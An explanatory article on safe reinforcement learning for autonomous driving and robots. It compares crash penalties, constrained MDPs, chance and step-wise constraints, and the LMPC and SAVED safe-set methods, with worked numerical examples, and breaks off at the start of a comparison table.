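# Safe reinforcement learning for driving: SAVED, safety critics and constrained policy methods

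## What does safety mean for a car or robot that learns by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn higher scores. It has produced superhuman Go players and capable robot controllers, mostly through harmless practice in simulators, but a mistake on a road or a factory floor can injure someone. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to restrict this learning so that harm stays rare or never happens.

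Safe reinforcement learning methods differ mainly in where they apply the restriction. Constrained policy methods limit the average harm a learner may cause, safety critics estimate the risk of each action, and action filters replace a dangerous action before the machine carries it out. SAVED (Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations) keeps a learner where it can get back to situations from which it has already succeeded. Its designers tested it on simulated navigation and on robot arms, but never on a car. Each method needs a definition of "safe", and the definitions in use permit very different behavior.

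### A merging car as a learning problem

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes a car learning a difficult merge, in which cars arrive from two sides and some must cross to the other. The *state* is what the car knows at a given moment: the lane layout and the position, speed and heading of every other car within 100 metres. An *action* is a choice such as accelerating, giving way or starting the lane change. The car makes ten decisions a second. It starts preparing 300 metres before a 100-metre merging area and travels at about 16 metres per second, so one attempt takes about 25 seconds, or 250 decisions.

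The *reward* is a score. For example, the car might earn 1 for completing a merge and lose a little for braking harshly. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the car uses to choose an action in each state. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected total reward.

Most of the reward arrives at the end, which makes it hard to tell whether slowing down in second four was a good idea. Many algorithms therefore estimate a *value function*, the total reward that the car can expect from a given state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$ from there:

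$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a common setting, a reward 250 steps away counts for about 8% of its full value. The related action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ gives the expected discounted total if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards, so the learner can use it to compare "go" with "wait" in its current state.

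A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This assumption fits merging poorly, because what the driver alongside does next depends on intentions that no sensor can detect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered this a serious limitation of the model for traffic, though most of the field still uses it.

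Algorithms also differ in whether they learn the *dynamics*, meaning how the next state follows from the current one. A *model-based* learner builds a predictor of what happens after each action and can use it to test a merge before attempting it. A *model-free* learner adjusts its policy or value estimates directly from experience. This difference matters a good deal for safety because a model-free learner generally discovers that a gap is too small by colliding or nearly colliding. A model-based learner may foresee the collision, but only if its predictor is accurate in that situation, which it may never have seen before.

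### The trouble with a crash penalty

The obvious way to teach a car not to crash is to subtract a penalty from its reward when it does, but it is hard to choose the size of the penalty. Designers set it by hand, or scale it with the damage or the speed at impact, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Suppose a car gets a reward of 1 for completing a merge, 0 for staying parked, and $-r$ for crashing. A policy that always attempts the merge and crashes with probability $p$ earns $(1-p)-pr$ on average, which is better than staying parked whenever $p<1/(1+r)$. With a penalty of $r=10$, attempting the merge is the better choice for any car that crashes on fewer than one attempt in eleven.

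Published reward functions have had this flaw. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took nine reward functions from papers on learning to drive and compared two trips: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. The strictest of the nine still rated driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, on a rough estimate of the teenagers' record. (One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world standards hardly apply to it.)

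Raising the penalty creates a problem at the start of training, when the car is bad at merging. If it crashes on half its attempts and each crash carries a penalty of 99, an attempt is worth about −49, while standing still is worth 0. The car therefore learns to stand still and never gets better at merging. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but think it can be overcome, either by starting from a policy that already drives tolerably or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Phasing in the penalty may well work in simulation, but on a real road it would penalize crashes least when the car is most likely to have them.

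Very rare accidents also create a statistical problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that holding the probability of an accident to $p$ requires an accident penalty $r$ much larger than $1/p$. For a target of one in a billion, the penalty must be well over a billion, while trips without an accident score between −1 and 1. The variance of the total reward grows roughly as $pr^2$, so the estimates the policy learns from become almost pure noise.

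Even with moderate numbers, a designer cannot work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety. This is the main complaint of Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The designer knows how many collisions are acceptable but has to set a penalty instead, and learns how many collisions it leads to only after training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, extend the complaint to all of deep learning. In one of their examples, a neural network had to work without half of its parameters, and the search for a suitable penalty took seven full training runs.

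Sometimes no penalty weight produces the desired behavior. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem, which is to choose $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to make $\cos x$ as small as possible while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$. The answer is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$. If a penalty $c\sin x$ is added to $\cos x$ in place of the limit, the best choice is $x=\pi/2$ for every $c$ below 1 and $x=0$ for every $c$ above 1. No value of $c$ gives anything in between. If $x$ stands for boldness, the result matches the earlier example of the merging car, which drives recklessly when the penalty is too low and stays parked when it is higher.

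Reinforcement learning is a slightly special case because a policy may choose at random, and mixing a bold policy with a timid one gives trade-offs between the two. A fixed penalty can still fail, however. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. Tossing a coin at every step solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three places scores that policy above all others. Unequal weights favour behaviour that breaks the requirement, and equal weights give every policy the same score.

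### Limits on total cost, on probability and on every step

The alternative is to keep harm out of the reward and put a limit on it. The standard model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Alongside the reward $r_t$, each step carries a *safety cost* $c_t$, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the learner has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d$$

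where $d$ is the *cost limit*. In words: among all policies whose expected total safety cost is at most $d$, find the one with the highest expected reward. Parking satisfies the limit too, but it earns nothing, so it loses to any policy that merges and stays within $d$.

The CMDP came from outside robotics. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high. These objectives are typical of communications networks, where average performance is often what matters.

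OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) uses money to explain how constrained reinforcement learning differs from the ordinary kind. Suppose a car earns a fare for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers set the fine in advance, and the collision rate depends on how the car learns to respond. In constrained learning, they choose an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car's rate falls to that level. This adjustable fine is called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and many constrained policy methods rely on one.

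But a limit does not make rare events easier to observe. If accidents happen once in a billion trips, a learner needs about a billion trips to see one, whether accidents are treated as a penalty or as a cost. This is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took safety out of the learned part and had a trajectory planner with fixed rules handle it.

Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, and the cost limit is $d=0.01$. The limit then permits an average of one crash per hundred trips. If each merge counts as a trip, a fleet that makes 100,000 merges a day could have a thousand crashes a day and still meet the limit. Because the limit applies to the average over all trips, the car could almost never crash in light traffic but crash often in rain.

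Discounting can loosen the limit further. Many papers discount the safety cost as they do the reward, and the merging car does its most dangerous manoeuvre late in the trip. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 250 counts as 0.08 of a crash, so a nominal limit of 0.01 would allow such a crash on about 12 trips in 100. Anyone quoting a cost limit should say whether it is discounted.

Two stricter kinds of requirement are in common use. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a trip contains any violation at all:

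$$\Pr_{\pi}\big[\text{a violation at some step } t\big]\le\delta$$

A *step-wise constraint* applies to every step separately. In its strongest form it demands $c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi_t$ at each step with probability 1, where the threshold $\xi_t$ may change along the way, as a speed limit does. (A weaker form asks only that the *expected* cost at each step stay below the threshold, which lets averages back in.)

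The three differ once the safety cost measures something that can last. Suppose the cost is 1 for each tenth of a second that the car spends dangerously close to another vehicle, and two policies each drive a hundred trips. Policy A drives 99 clean trips and tailgates for ten seconds straight on the other. Policy B gets too close for a tenth of a second on every trip.

| Requirement | Policy A: one long violation in 100 trips | Policy B: one brief violation on every trip |
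|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 1 per trip | Allowed (average 1) | Allowed (average 1) |
| At least 95% of trips free of violations | Allowed (99%) | Forbidden (0%) |
| No violation at any step | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The two policies are equivalent under the cost limit. The chance constraint favors the one that tailgates for ten seconds, because it measures how many trips include a violation, not how severe the violations are in each trip. The step-wise constraint rules out both, but it usually lowers reward. For example, the car might wait a long time for a gap.

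A simple inequality connects the total-cost and chance versions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of any violation can therefore guarantee it by limiting the expected (undiscounted) number of violations to 0.01. This limit can be much stricter than necessary. Policy A has violations on only one trip in a hundred, so it meets the 1% target, but it averages one violation per trip, which is 100 times the limit. If the first violation ends the trip, as a crash does, the two quantities are equal and the limit is no stricter than the target.

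*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposed a measure of how long unsafe behavior continues without a break, which total cost doesn't show. The measure divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each trip by the trip's length. It then takes the highest result from each batch of experience and averages these over a stretch of training, or averages only the highest of them. The paper illustrates the measure with two paths of similar total cost, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with never more than three.

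They then ran five algorithms on a toy task in which an agent tries to get near the centre of a forbidden disc. On the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC had the same average cost per step over all of training, 0.11. CPO is the method from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes. In the last third of training, however, CPO scored 0.20 on the new measure and WCSAC scored 0.50. In 50-step episodes, those scores correspond to roughly 10 and 25 consecutive steps inside the disc.

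A low score on this measure does not necessarily mean that an algorithm is safe. The measure records how long a violation lasts but not how hard the impact is, so a fatal collision lasting a single time step would barely raise the score. The lowest late score in that test, 0.19, went to an algorithm that had settled on a short route straight through the forbidden zone and finished with a total cost of 9, above the limit of 5.

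### Safe while learning, safe afterwards, safe on the road

In the same experiment, CPO had shorter violations during training, but its final policy had a cost of 8.28 per episode, well over the limit of 5. WCSAC's final policy had a cost of 0.01. Which algorithm was safer depends on whether we judge the training or the final policy.

*Safety during learning* is harder to guarantee, and trying to achieve it is called *safe exploration*. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) gave an influential early formulation of the problem in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They observed that most exploration algorithms assumed a learner could get from any state to any other, and so could eventually recover from any mistake. That assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. People take precautions when learning a dangerous skill. A novice pilot of a model helicopter hovers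 so low that cutting the power still lands it safely, and someone who wants to practise driving on snow first goes slowly to a wide open space.

Moldovan and Abbeel turned this into a definition. A policy is safe at level $\delta$ if, whenever someone calls the learner back, a return policy exists that brings it home with probability at least $\delta$. They defined safety for policies rather than individual states because a manoeuvre that is harmless once may be ruinous when repeated. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, so they enforced a stricter condition that a computer can check. In a successor, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), the learner starts from a few states known to be safe and cautiously expands the set. SAVED belongs to the same line of thought.

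Ray and colleagues thought the emphasis on reversibility was misplaced, since it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a car that has merged onto the motorway cannot go back to the slip road. They preferred to count harm, and proposed the *cost rate*, the total safety cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. This is easy to compare between algorithms, but, as they acknowledged, a long safe period can offset serious early harm in the average. A car that crashes 3,000 times in its first 10,000 trips and never again has averaged 0.01 crashes per trip after 300,000 trips.

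*Safety once training ends* applies only to the finished policy. Wachi and colleagues sorted the main algorithms by whether they aim for safety during training or only afterwards, and found that this roughly follows the type of constraint. Methods that limit total cost usually aim to meet the limit by the time learning has converged, and only encourage safety before then. Methods with step-wise constraints more often try to guarantee safety throughout training. Safety after training may be enough for a car that learns in a simulator, because simulated crashes hurt nobody. It may also be enough for a car that learns from a fixed set of recorded drives, because the car takes no actions while it learns.

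*Safety in the real world after training in simulation* does not follow from either. A policy can respect its cost limit in the simulator because the simulated drivers brake when it cuts in, and real drivers may not. Ramirez and colleagues, who favour constraints, concede the general point that a requirement met on the training data may fail on new data. The only direct check is to test on the road, which is feasible only for loose limits. About 300 crash-free trips are enough to be 95% confident that the crash rate is below one in a hundred trips, but a limit of one in a billion requires about three billion crash-free trips.

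Ray and colleagues took safe exploration seriously because they expected this gap to push the field towards training in the real world, as human behaviour is so hard to simulate. In November 2019 they proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its standard formalism, and released Safety Gym, a set of test environments to go with it. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that there was no consensus on the right formalism. Five years later, the survey by Wachi and colleagues listed seven formulations in common use, with the limit on expected total cost among the most popular.

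The main objection Ray and colleagues had to answer was that a designer can get a safety cost wrong just as easily as a reward. They replied that prohibitions are easier to reuse than goals, since "do not hit a person" holds whatever the robot is building, and that a system could learn its costs from human judgements just as others learn rewards. This seems right about hitting people, but it helps less with the merging car, where most of the difficulty lies in the cases short of a collision. The 2024 review of driving rewards found no definition of safety in the industry's standards, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, that a designer could turn into a reward. A designer writing a safety cost has to supply that definition too, beginning with how small a gap between two cars should count as a violation.

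## How does SAVED explore while keeping a way back to known states?

SAVED lets the robot try something new only when it has a plan that ends close to a state from which it has already completed the task. The algorithm counts those states as safe without the designer having to judge how small a gap is dangerous. This removes only part of the difficulty, because the designer still has to specify which states are forbidden.

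The idea comes from *model predictive control* (MPC), a method from control engineering. An MPC controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, executes the first one, and plans again from the resulting state. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, described a version that improves as it repeats a task. They called it learning model predictive control (LMPC) and soon applied it to racing.

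### Plans that end where an earlier lap has been

Short plans are dangerous for a race car. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a bend it can take at 10, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second each second. It needs 50 metres to slow down. If the controller plans only one second ahead, its plans cover about 30 metres, so full throttle looks like the best choice until the bend is about 30 metres away, which is too close for the car to slow down in time.

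LMPC solves this by storing earlier laps. The car drives the first lap slowly, say at a steady 10 metres per second, and the controller stores every state the car passes through, including its position, speed and heading. These states form the *safe set*. On the next lap, every plan must end in a stored state. The only stored speed is 10 metres per second, so a one-second plan can speed up only if it leaves time to brake back to 10. With these brakes, the car never exceeds 18 metres per second on that lap. If the car finishes the lap, the faster states join the safe set, and on the following lap it could reach up to 26. The car doesn't enter the bend too fast, because every stored state comes from a lap that got round it.

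In symbols, the controller solves this problem at every step:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\;\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}h(s_k,a_k)+Q(s_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k),\quad s_k\in\mathcal{X},\quad a_k\in\mathcal{U},\quad s_N\in\mathcal{S}$$

The plan has $N$ actions. The function $h$ gives the cost of each step, which in racing is 1 until the car crosses the finish line, so the total cost is the lap time. The model $f$ predicts the next state. $\mathcal{X}$ contains the permitted states, such as those on the track, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains the actions that the steering, engine and brakes can deliver. The last condition requires the plan to end in the safe set $\mathcal{S}$. For each stored state, $Q$ is the lowest cost of reaching the finish from there in any earlier lap. The controller uses $Q$ to evaluate the end of a plan, so the plan can be short.

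### What Rosolia and Borrelli proved

Their first theorem is that a permitted plan exists at every step of every lap. Suppose the current plan ends in the stored state $s_N$. The car executes the first action and, if the model is exact, arrives where the plan predicted, so the rest of the plan is still usable. The controller also has a record of the action the car took from $s_N$ on an earlier lap, which leads to another stored state. Adding that action to the end of the old plan gives a new full-length plan that satisfies every constraint. There may be better plans, but this one is always available, and the same argument applies at the next step.

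The second theorem is that a lap's expected cost is never higher than the previous lap's. At the starting line, the controller could repeat the previous lap, so its best plan has an expected cost no higher than that lap's. At each later step it could keep to the plan from the step before, extended as above, so replanning cannot raise the expected total. The expected cost of the lap the car drives is therefore no higher than the first plan's.

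A third theorem shows that if the laps settle into a fixed trajectory, that trajectory is optimal, provided the problem is strictly convex and some further conditions hold. Strict convexity rules out inferior solutions where a search can get stuck. Steering round an obstacle is not a convex problem, so the theorem can be adapted to show only *local* optimality there, meaning that no small change would improve the trajectory, although a quite different route might.

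Rosolia and Borrelli illustrated this with a simulated car that had to get around an obstacle and stop at a target. The first route took 39 steps, and the next four attempts took 21, 18, 17 and 16. A conventional solver that started from the 16-step route could not improve on it. In a second version, the controller had to estimate the car's maximum acceleration. It started at a quarter of the true value, corrected the estimate as the car drove, and also reached 16 steps after seven attempts.

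The theorems require every attempt to start from the same state and the first to succeed without breaking a constraint, which is easy for a race car because it can go round very slowly. The dynamics and the step cost must also be continuous. A cost of 1 per step does not strictly qualify, because it drops to 0 at the target. Most importantly, the model must match the real system exactly. Rosolia and Borrelli wrote that all the guarantees are lost under random disturbances, as they are for any MPC method that assumes a deterministic world.

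Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*, recovered the guarantees for linear systems with disturbances. In these systems, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action, plus a disturbance that must stay within known bounds. The safe set contains every state that the disturbances could have produced on earlier runs, not just those that occurred. The controller accepts a plan only if it satisfies the constraints for every possible disturbance. Under these conditions, the constraints always hold, and the worst-case cost never rises from one run to the next.

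This protection takes a lot of computing because an exact planner has to check every combination of extreme disturbances, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With two extremes per step, a ten-step plan has 1,024 combinations. Rosolia and Borrelli therefore also proposed a practical version that approximates the safe set and the costs from simulated runs.

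### From the theorems to the race track

A car's behaviour at the limit of its grip is nonlinear and not exactly known. Rosolia, Carvalho and Borrelli (2016), in *Autonomous Racing using Learning Model Predictive Control*, acknowledged that racing breaks the assumption of a perfect model. They had the controller re-estimate the car's behaviour at each step from data it had recorded in similar states. They tested it on a single corner in CarSim, a detailed vehicle simulator, with the controller planning one second ahead. Travel time fell until the car was cutting the corner up to the edge of the permitted road.

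Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car*, moved to a real car at one-tenth scale. The car first drove two laps at a constant speed of about 1.2 metres per second. To save computing time, the controller used only a small part of the safe set at each step, made up of the 20 nearest states from each of the last two laps and all the points between them. Lap times fell until levelling off after 29 laps, by which time the car was cornering at close to 1 g. The controller took under 10 milliseconds on average to find each plan, compared with 90 for the earlier method.

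Adding the states that lie between stored ones makes the problem easier to solve, but no car has been in the added states. They are also safe if the system is linear, but for a nonlinear system, adding them generally forfeits the guarantees, according to the 2016 paper on iterative tasks. The racing controllers therefore kept the structure of LMPC, but its proof no longer applied to them.

Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2023) later ran LMPC on a full-scale car from the Indy Autonomous Challenge at a road course in Indiana. Their controller, described in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing*, used a physics-based model of the car with a learned correction for the model's errors. All of these cars used LMPC rather than SAVED.

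### What SAVED needs before it starts

*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adapted LMPC to robots whose dynamics are unknown at the start. Rosolia and Borrelli were co-authors, and the work first appeared in 2019.

SAVED makes three assumptions. The task must be repetitive, with nearly the same starting state each time and a fixed, known goal. The designer must supply a way to check whether a state breaks a constraint, for instance by lying inside an obstacle. The designer also needs a modest number of demonstrations that reach the goal without breaking a constraint. These can come from a person steering the robot by remote control or from a simple hand-tuned controller, even if they are clumsy or slow.

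The demonstrations allow the designer to use a simple *task cost* of 1 for every step outside the goal and 0 inside it. This cost measures how long the robot takes to reach the goal and does not account for harm. It is easy to write and hard to game, but a robot learning from scratch can't use it to tell better actions from worse ones until it first reaches the goal. Demonstrations give the robot examples of reaching the goal before it starts learning.

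SAVED uses these to build a model of the dynamics, an estimate of the remaining task cost, and a safe set. Each replaces something that LMPC either assumes or records exactly.

### Five networks in place of a known model

SAVED's dynamics model follows PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), the method Chua, Calandra and colleagues presented in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). PETS trains several neural networks to predict what happens after each action, and SAVED uses five. Each network predicts the next state as a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, and trains on its own random sample of the recorded data. The samples are drawn with replacement, so some records appear more than once and others not at all.

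This arrangement captures two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, such as slack in a robot's cables, and is reflected in the spread of each bell curve. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data and appears as differences between the networks' predictions. For a movement the robot has made many times, the five networks might predict that its gripper will end up at 10.1, 10.0, 10.2, 9.9 and 10.0 centimetres. In a corner it has never visited, they might predict 8, 10, 13, 9 and 15.

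The planner tests a sequence of actions by running it through the model many times. Each simulated run, or *rollout*, uses one network throughout and draws each next state at random from the normal distribution that network predicts. Chua and colleagues reasoned that the true dynamics do not change from moment to moment, so a rollout should follow a single hypothesis about them.

Disagreement between the networks is a useful warning sign, but the planner can't rely on it completely. All five networks learn from the same experience, so they may all make the same wrong prediction about a slippery patch that the robot has never crossed. The planner can't rely on the spread of each bell curve instead, since Chua and colleagues warn that it can take arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data. Both measures can therefore fail in unfamiliar states, where a safe explorer most needs accurate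 estimates of uncertainty.

PETS usually gathers its first data by taking random actions, as *Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes. That would be a bad way to start for a robot near people or expensive equipment. SAVED trains its first networks on the demonstrations instead.

SAVED also trains five networks to estimate the *value function*, here the expected remaining task cost. At first, the training targets come from the demonstrations. If a demonstration reached the goal at step 70, its state at step 30 had 40 steps to go. Once the robot acts on its own, SAVED updates the estimates by *temporal-difference learning*, which moves the estimate for each state towards the cost of one step plus the estimate for the next state.

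### A safe set with blurred edges

SAVED's safe set starts with the states in the demonstrations. Pure LMPC requires a plan to end exactly on a stored state, which is impractical for a noisy robot with an approximate model. SAVED therefore lets a plan end at any state within a distance $\alpha$ of a stored one. This is equivalent to a density estimate with a "top-hat" kernel of width $\alpha$, but the algorithm only has to find the nearest stored state and check its distance.

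If $\alpha$ is very small, the robot can barely leave its demonstrated paths and may fail to find any plan that makes progress. With a large $\alpha$, the robot enters states from which there is little evidence that it can succeed.

Another difficulty is that a single distance combines quantities of different kinds. In SAVED's navigation tests, the state consisted of two positions and two velocities, and $\alpha$ was 3. Suppose the safe set includes a state in which the robot is 10 units from a wall and approaching it at speed 1. A second state, 9 units from the wall at speed 3.8, is at a distance of $\sqrt{1^2+2.8^2}\approx 2.97$ from the first, so it may also count as safe, although the robot is moving almost four times as fast.

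Nearest-neighbour distances are also poorly suited to camera images, which consist of thousands of numbers, whereas each state in SAVED's tasks had fewer than 17. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) includes a successor called LS3 that first compresses each image.

### The problem SAVED solves at every step

With these parts in place, SAVED looks for the sequence of $H$ actions that solves

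$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} C(s_{t+i},a_{t+i})+V(s_{t+H})\Big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & s_{t+i+1}\sim f_\theta(s_{t+i},a_{t+i}),\quad i=0,\dots,H-1\\
& \rho_\alpha(s_{t+H})>0\\
& \Pr\big[\,s_t,\dots,s_{t+H}\in\mathcal{X}\,\big]\ge\beta
\end{aligned}$$

The first line adds the task cost $C$ over the planning window to the value estimate $V$ at the end of it. Every 10-step plan that stays outside the goal has a total task cost of 10, so the comparison between such plans depends entirely on $V$.

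The second line replaces LMPC's exact model with the learned one. It also replaces LMPC's equals sign with $\sim$, which means that the next state is drawn at random from the learned model's prediction.

The third line is the safe-set condition. The density $\rho_\alpha$ is positive only within $\alpha$ of a stored state, so the plan must end near a state from which the robot has completed the task. (The general form of the algorithm allows a threshold above zero, but Thananjeyan and colleagues used zero throughout and adjusted $\alpha$ instead.) Earlier states in the plan can be anywhere the constraints allow, which lets the robot explore.

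The last line is a chance constraint: the probability that every state in the window is permitted must be at least $\beta$. With $\beta=0.8$, the model's predicted chance of a violation within the window can be up to 20%.

SAVED plans with the *cross-entropy method*. It draws many action sequences from a bell curve, tests them in the model, discards those that fail a constraint, and scores the rest. It then moves and narrows the curve to fit the best sequences and draws again. For example, if the first steering angles centre on 0 degrees with a spread of 10, and the best results come from angles around 6, the next round might centre on 6 with a spread of 4. After a few rounds, SAVED executes the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the search at the next step.

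The cross-entropy method needs no gradients and can handle constraints of any shape, but it is slow, which makes it hard to use on a robot that needs many decisions a second. A single bell curve also fits poorly when there are two good answers, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Thananjeyan and colleagues had this problem with a gripper, which has to be either open or closed, so they automated its motion. Some later planners replace the cross-entropy method. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses MPPI instead in its version of PETS, citing better performance in earlier work.

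### One planning step with numbers

Imagine a mobile robot that has to get round a crate. Its plans are 10 steps long, $\beta$ is 0.8, and the planner tests each sequence with 20 rollouts. The limit on violations is therefore 20% of 20, so the planner discards a sequence if more than 4 rollouts hit the crate. The safe-set rule is stricter: a single rollout that ends too far from a stored state is enough to reject the sequence. Suppose the search has produced four candidates. (In this example, a rollout that clips the crate continues to its end point.)

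| Candidate | Rollouts that hit the crate | Rollouts that end near a stored state | Expected task cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the demonstrated detour | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 + 24 = 34 | Allowed |
| Pass closer to the crate | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 + 19 = 29 | Allowed and chosen |
| Brush past the crate | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 + 15 = 25 | Discarded for collisions |
| Cross unexplored floor | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 10 + 13 = 23 | Discarded by the safe-set rule |

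The robot takes the first action of the second plan, observes where it is, and plans again. It rejected a plan with no predicted collisions because that plan might lead somewhere unfamiliar, and chose one with a predicted 15% chance of hitting the crate. The setting of $\beta$ permits this collision risk. At $\beta=1$, the robot would reject the second plan too and take the detour.

With $\beta=0.8$, SAVED can accept a plan even when one of its five networks predicts a collision in every rollout. If the planner divides 20 rollouts evenly, each network produces four. If four networks predict no collisions and the fifth always predicts one, only 4 of the 20 rollouts end in a collision, and the plan passes. The robot will then hit the crate if the fifth network is the accurate one.

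Twenty rollouts also give only a rough estimate. A sequence with a 30% chance of collision in the model will produce 4 or fewer collisions about 24% of the time. The planner tests many sequences and picks the best-scoring one that passes, so it will tend to favour risky shortcuts that happened to collide less often than expected in their rollouts. Setting $\beta$ to 1 reduces this risk but does not remove it, since a sequence with a 10% chance of collision gets through 20 rollouts without one about 12% of the time.

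### A limit on each window, not on the episode

SAVED's chance constraint applies to one planning window, whereas the one described earlier applied to a whole trip, so small risks accumulate over an episode. Suppose an episode consists of ten consecutive windows, each with an independent 5% true risk of a violation. The chance of getting through all ten without a violation is $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$, so about 40% of episodes include one, even though each window is well within the 20% risk that $\beta=0.8$ allows. If every window had the full 20% risk, about 89% of episodes would include a violation.

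The robot replans after every step, so the risk over a real episode can differ from the risk of the original plan. If it drifts towards the crate, it may steer away, which lowers the risk. It may also choose a slightly risky plan at every step and stay close to the crate for a long time. The value of $\beta$ does not determine which of these happens, so a designer can't convert it into a violation rate for the episode.

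To keep the total risk over the ten windows at 5%, a designer could set a stricter limit of about 0.5% per window, or $\beta\approx 0.995$. With fewer than 200 rollouts per sequence, a single violation would exceed this limit, so the planner would reject any sequence with a violation. Measuring such small risks would require far more rollouts per sequence, and the model's accuracy would still limit the accuracy of the estimates.

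### How the robot outgrows its demonstrations

After each episode, SAVED retrains the dynamics and value networks on all of the robot's experience, including failures. But it adds new states to the safe set only from episodes that ended in the goal.

The robot improves as its safe set grows. At first, its plans must end near a demonstrated path, but they can cut a corner on the way. If the shortcut works, the states along it join the safe set, and the next episode's plans can end there and cut the corner further. The race car improved in a similar way, reaching a higher top speed with each lap. On a surgical robot, SAVED learned to complete part of a knot-tying task in about 22 steps, compared with 34 in the demonstrations.

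The planner can take a new route in one go only if the route rejoins the safe set within the planning window. With a 10-step window, it can't take a better route that needs 30 steps to rejoin. It might reach that route by widening the safe set gradually, but only if the intermediate routes are also possible and the planner scores them as better. A robot whose demonstrations all pass a large obstacle on the left may never find a quicker route on the right.

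The algorithm can also drop the oldest states from the set, because a changing policy may lose the ability to finish from places it no longer visits. But Thananjeyan and colleagues found that keeping all the states worked well in their experiments.

One success is also weak evidence that a state is safe. Suppose the robot has to pass through a gap where it gets stuck half the time. If it gets through on the first try and reaches the goal, every state on that path joins the safe set, including the one just before the gap. Later plans may then end at that state, even though the robot has only a 50% chance of reaching the goal from there. In a deterministic world, one success would be enough, because repeating the same actions gives the same result.

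### Why the proof does not carry over

LMPC's proof depends on the robot arriving where its plan predicted. If it arrives somewhere else, the rest of the old plan may no longer end in the safe set, and the recorded action that would have extended the plan starts from a state the robot won't reach. After the first prediction error, the proof therefore no longer guarantees that the robot has a next plan. A learned model makes such errors all the time, though most are small.

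The guarantee can still hold when disturbances are random. *ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) extended the theory to nonlinear systems with such disturbances. Its safe set contains every state that the disturbances could have led to, so the lucky robot's path at the gap does not qualify if any disturbance would have left it stuck. But the proof assumes known dynamics, disturbances with a known distribution and fixed bounds, and an exact solution to the planning problem. The paper acknowledges that exact solutions are typically not achievable, and its experiments use approximations.

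| Method | System | Model | Guarantee |
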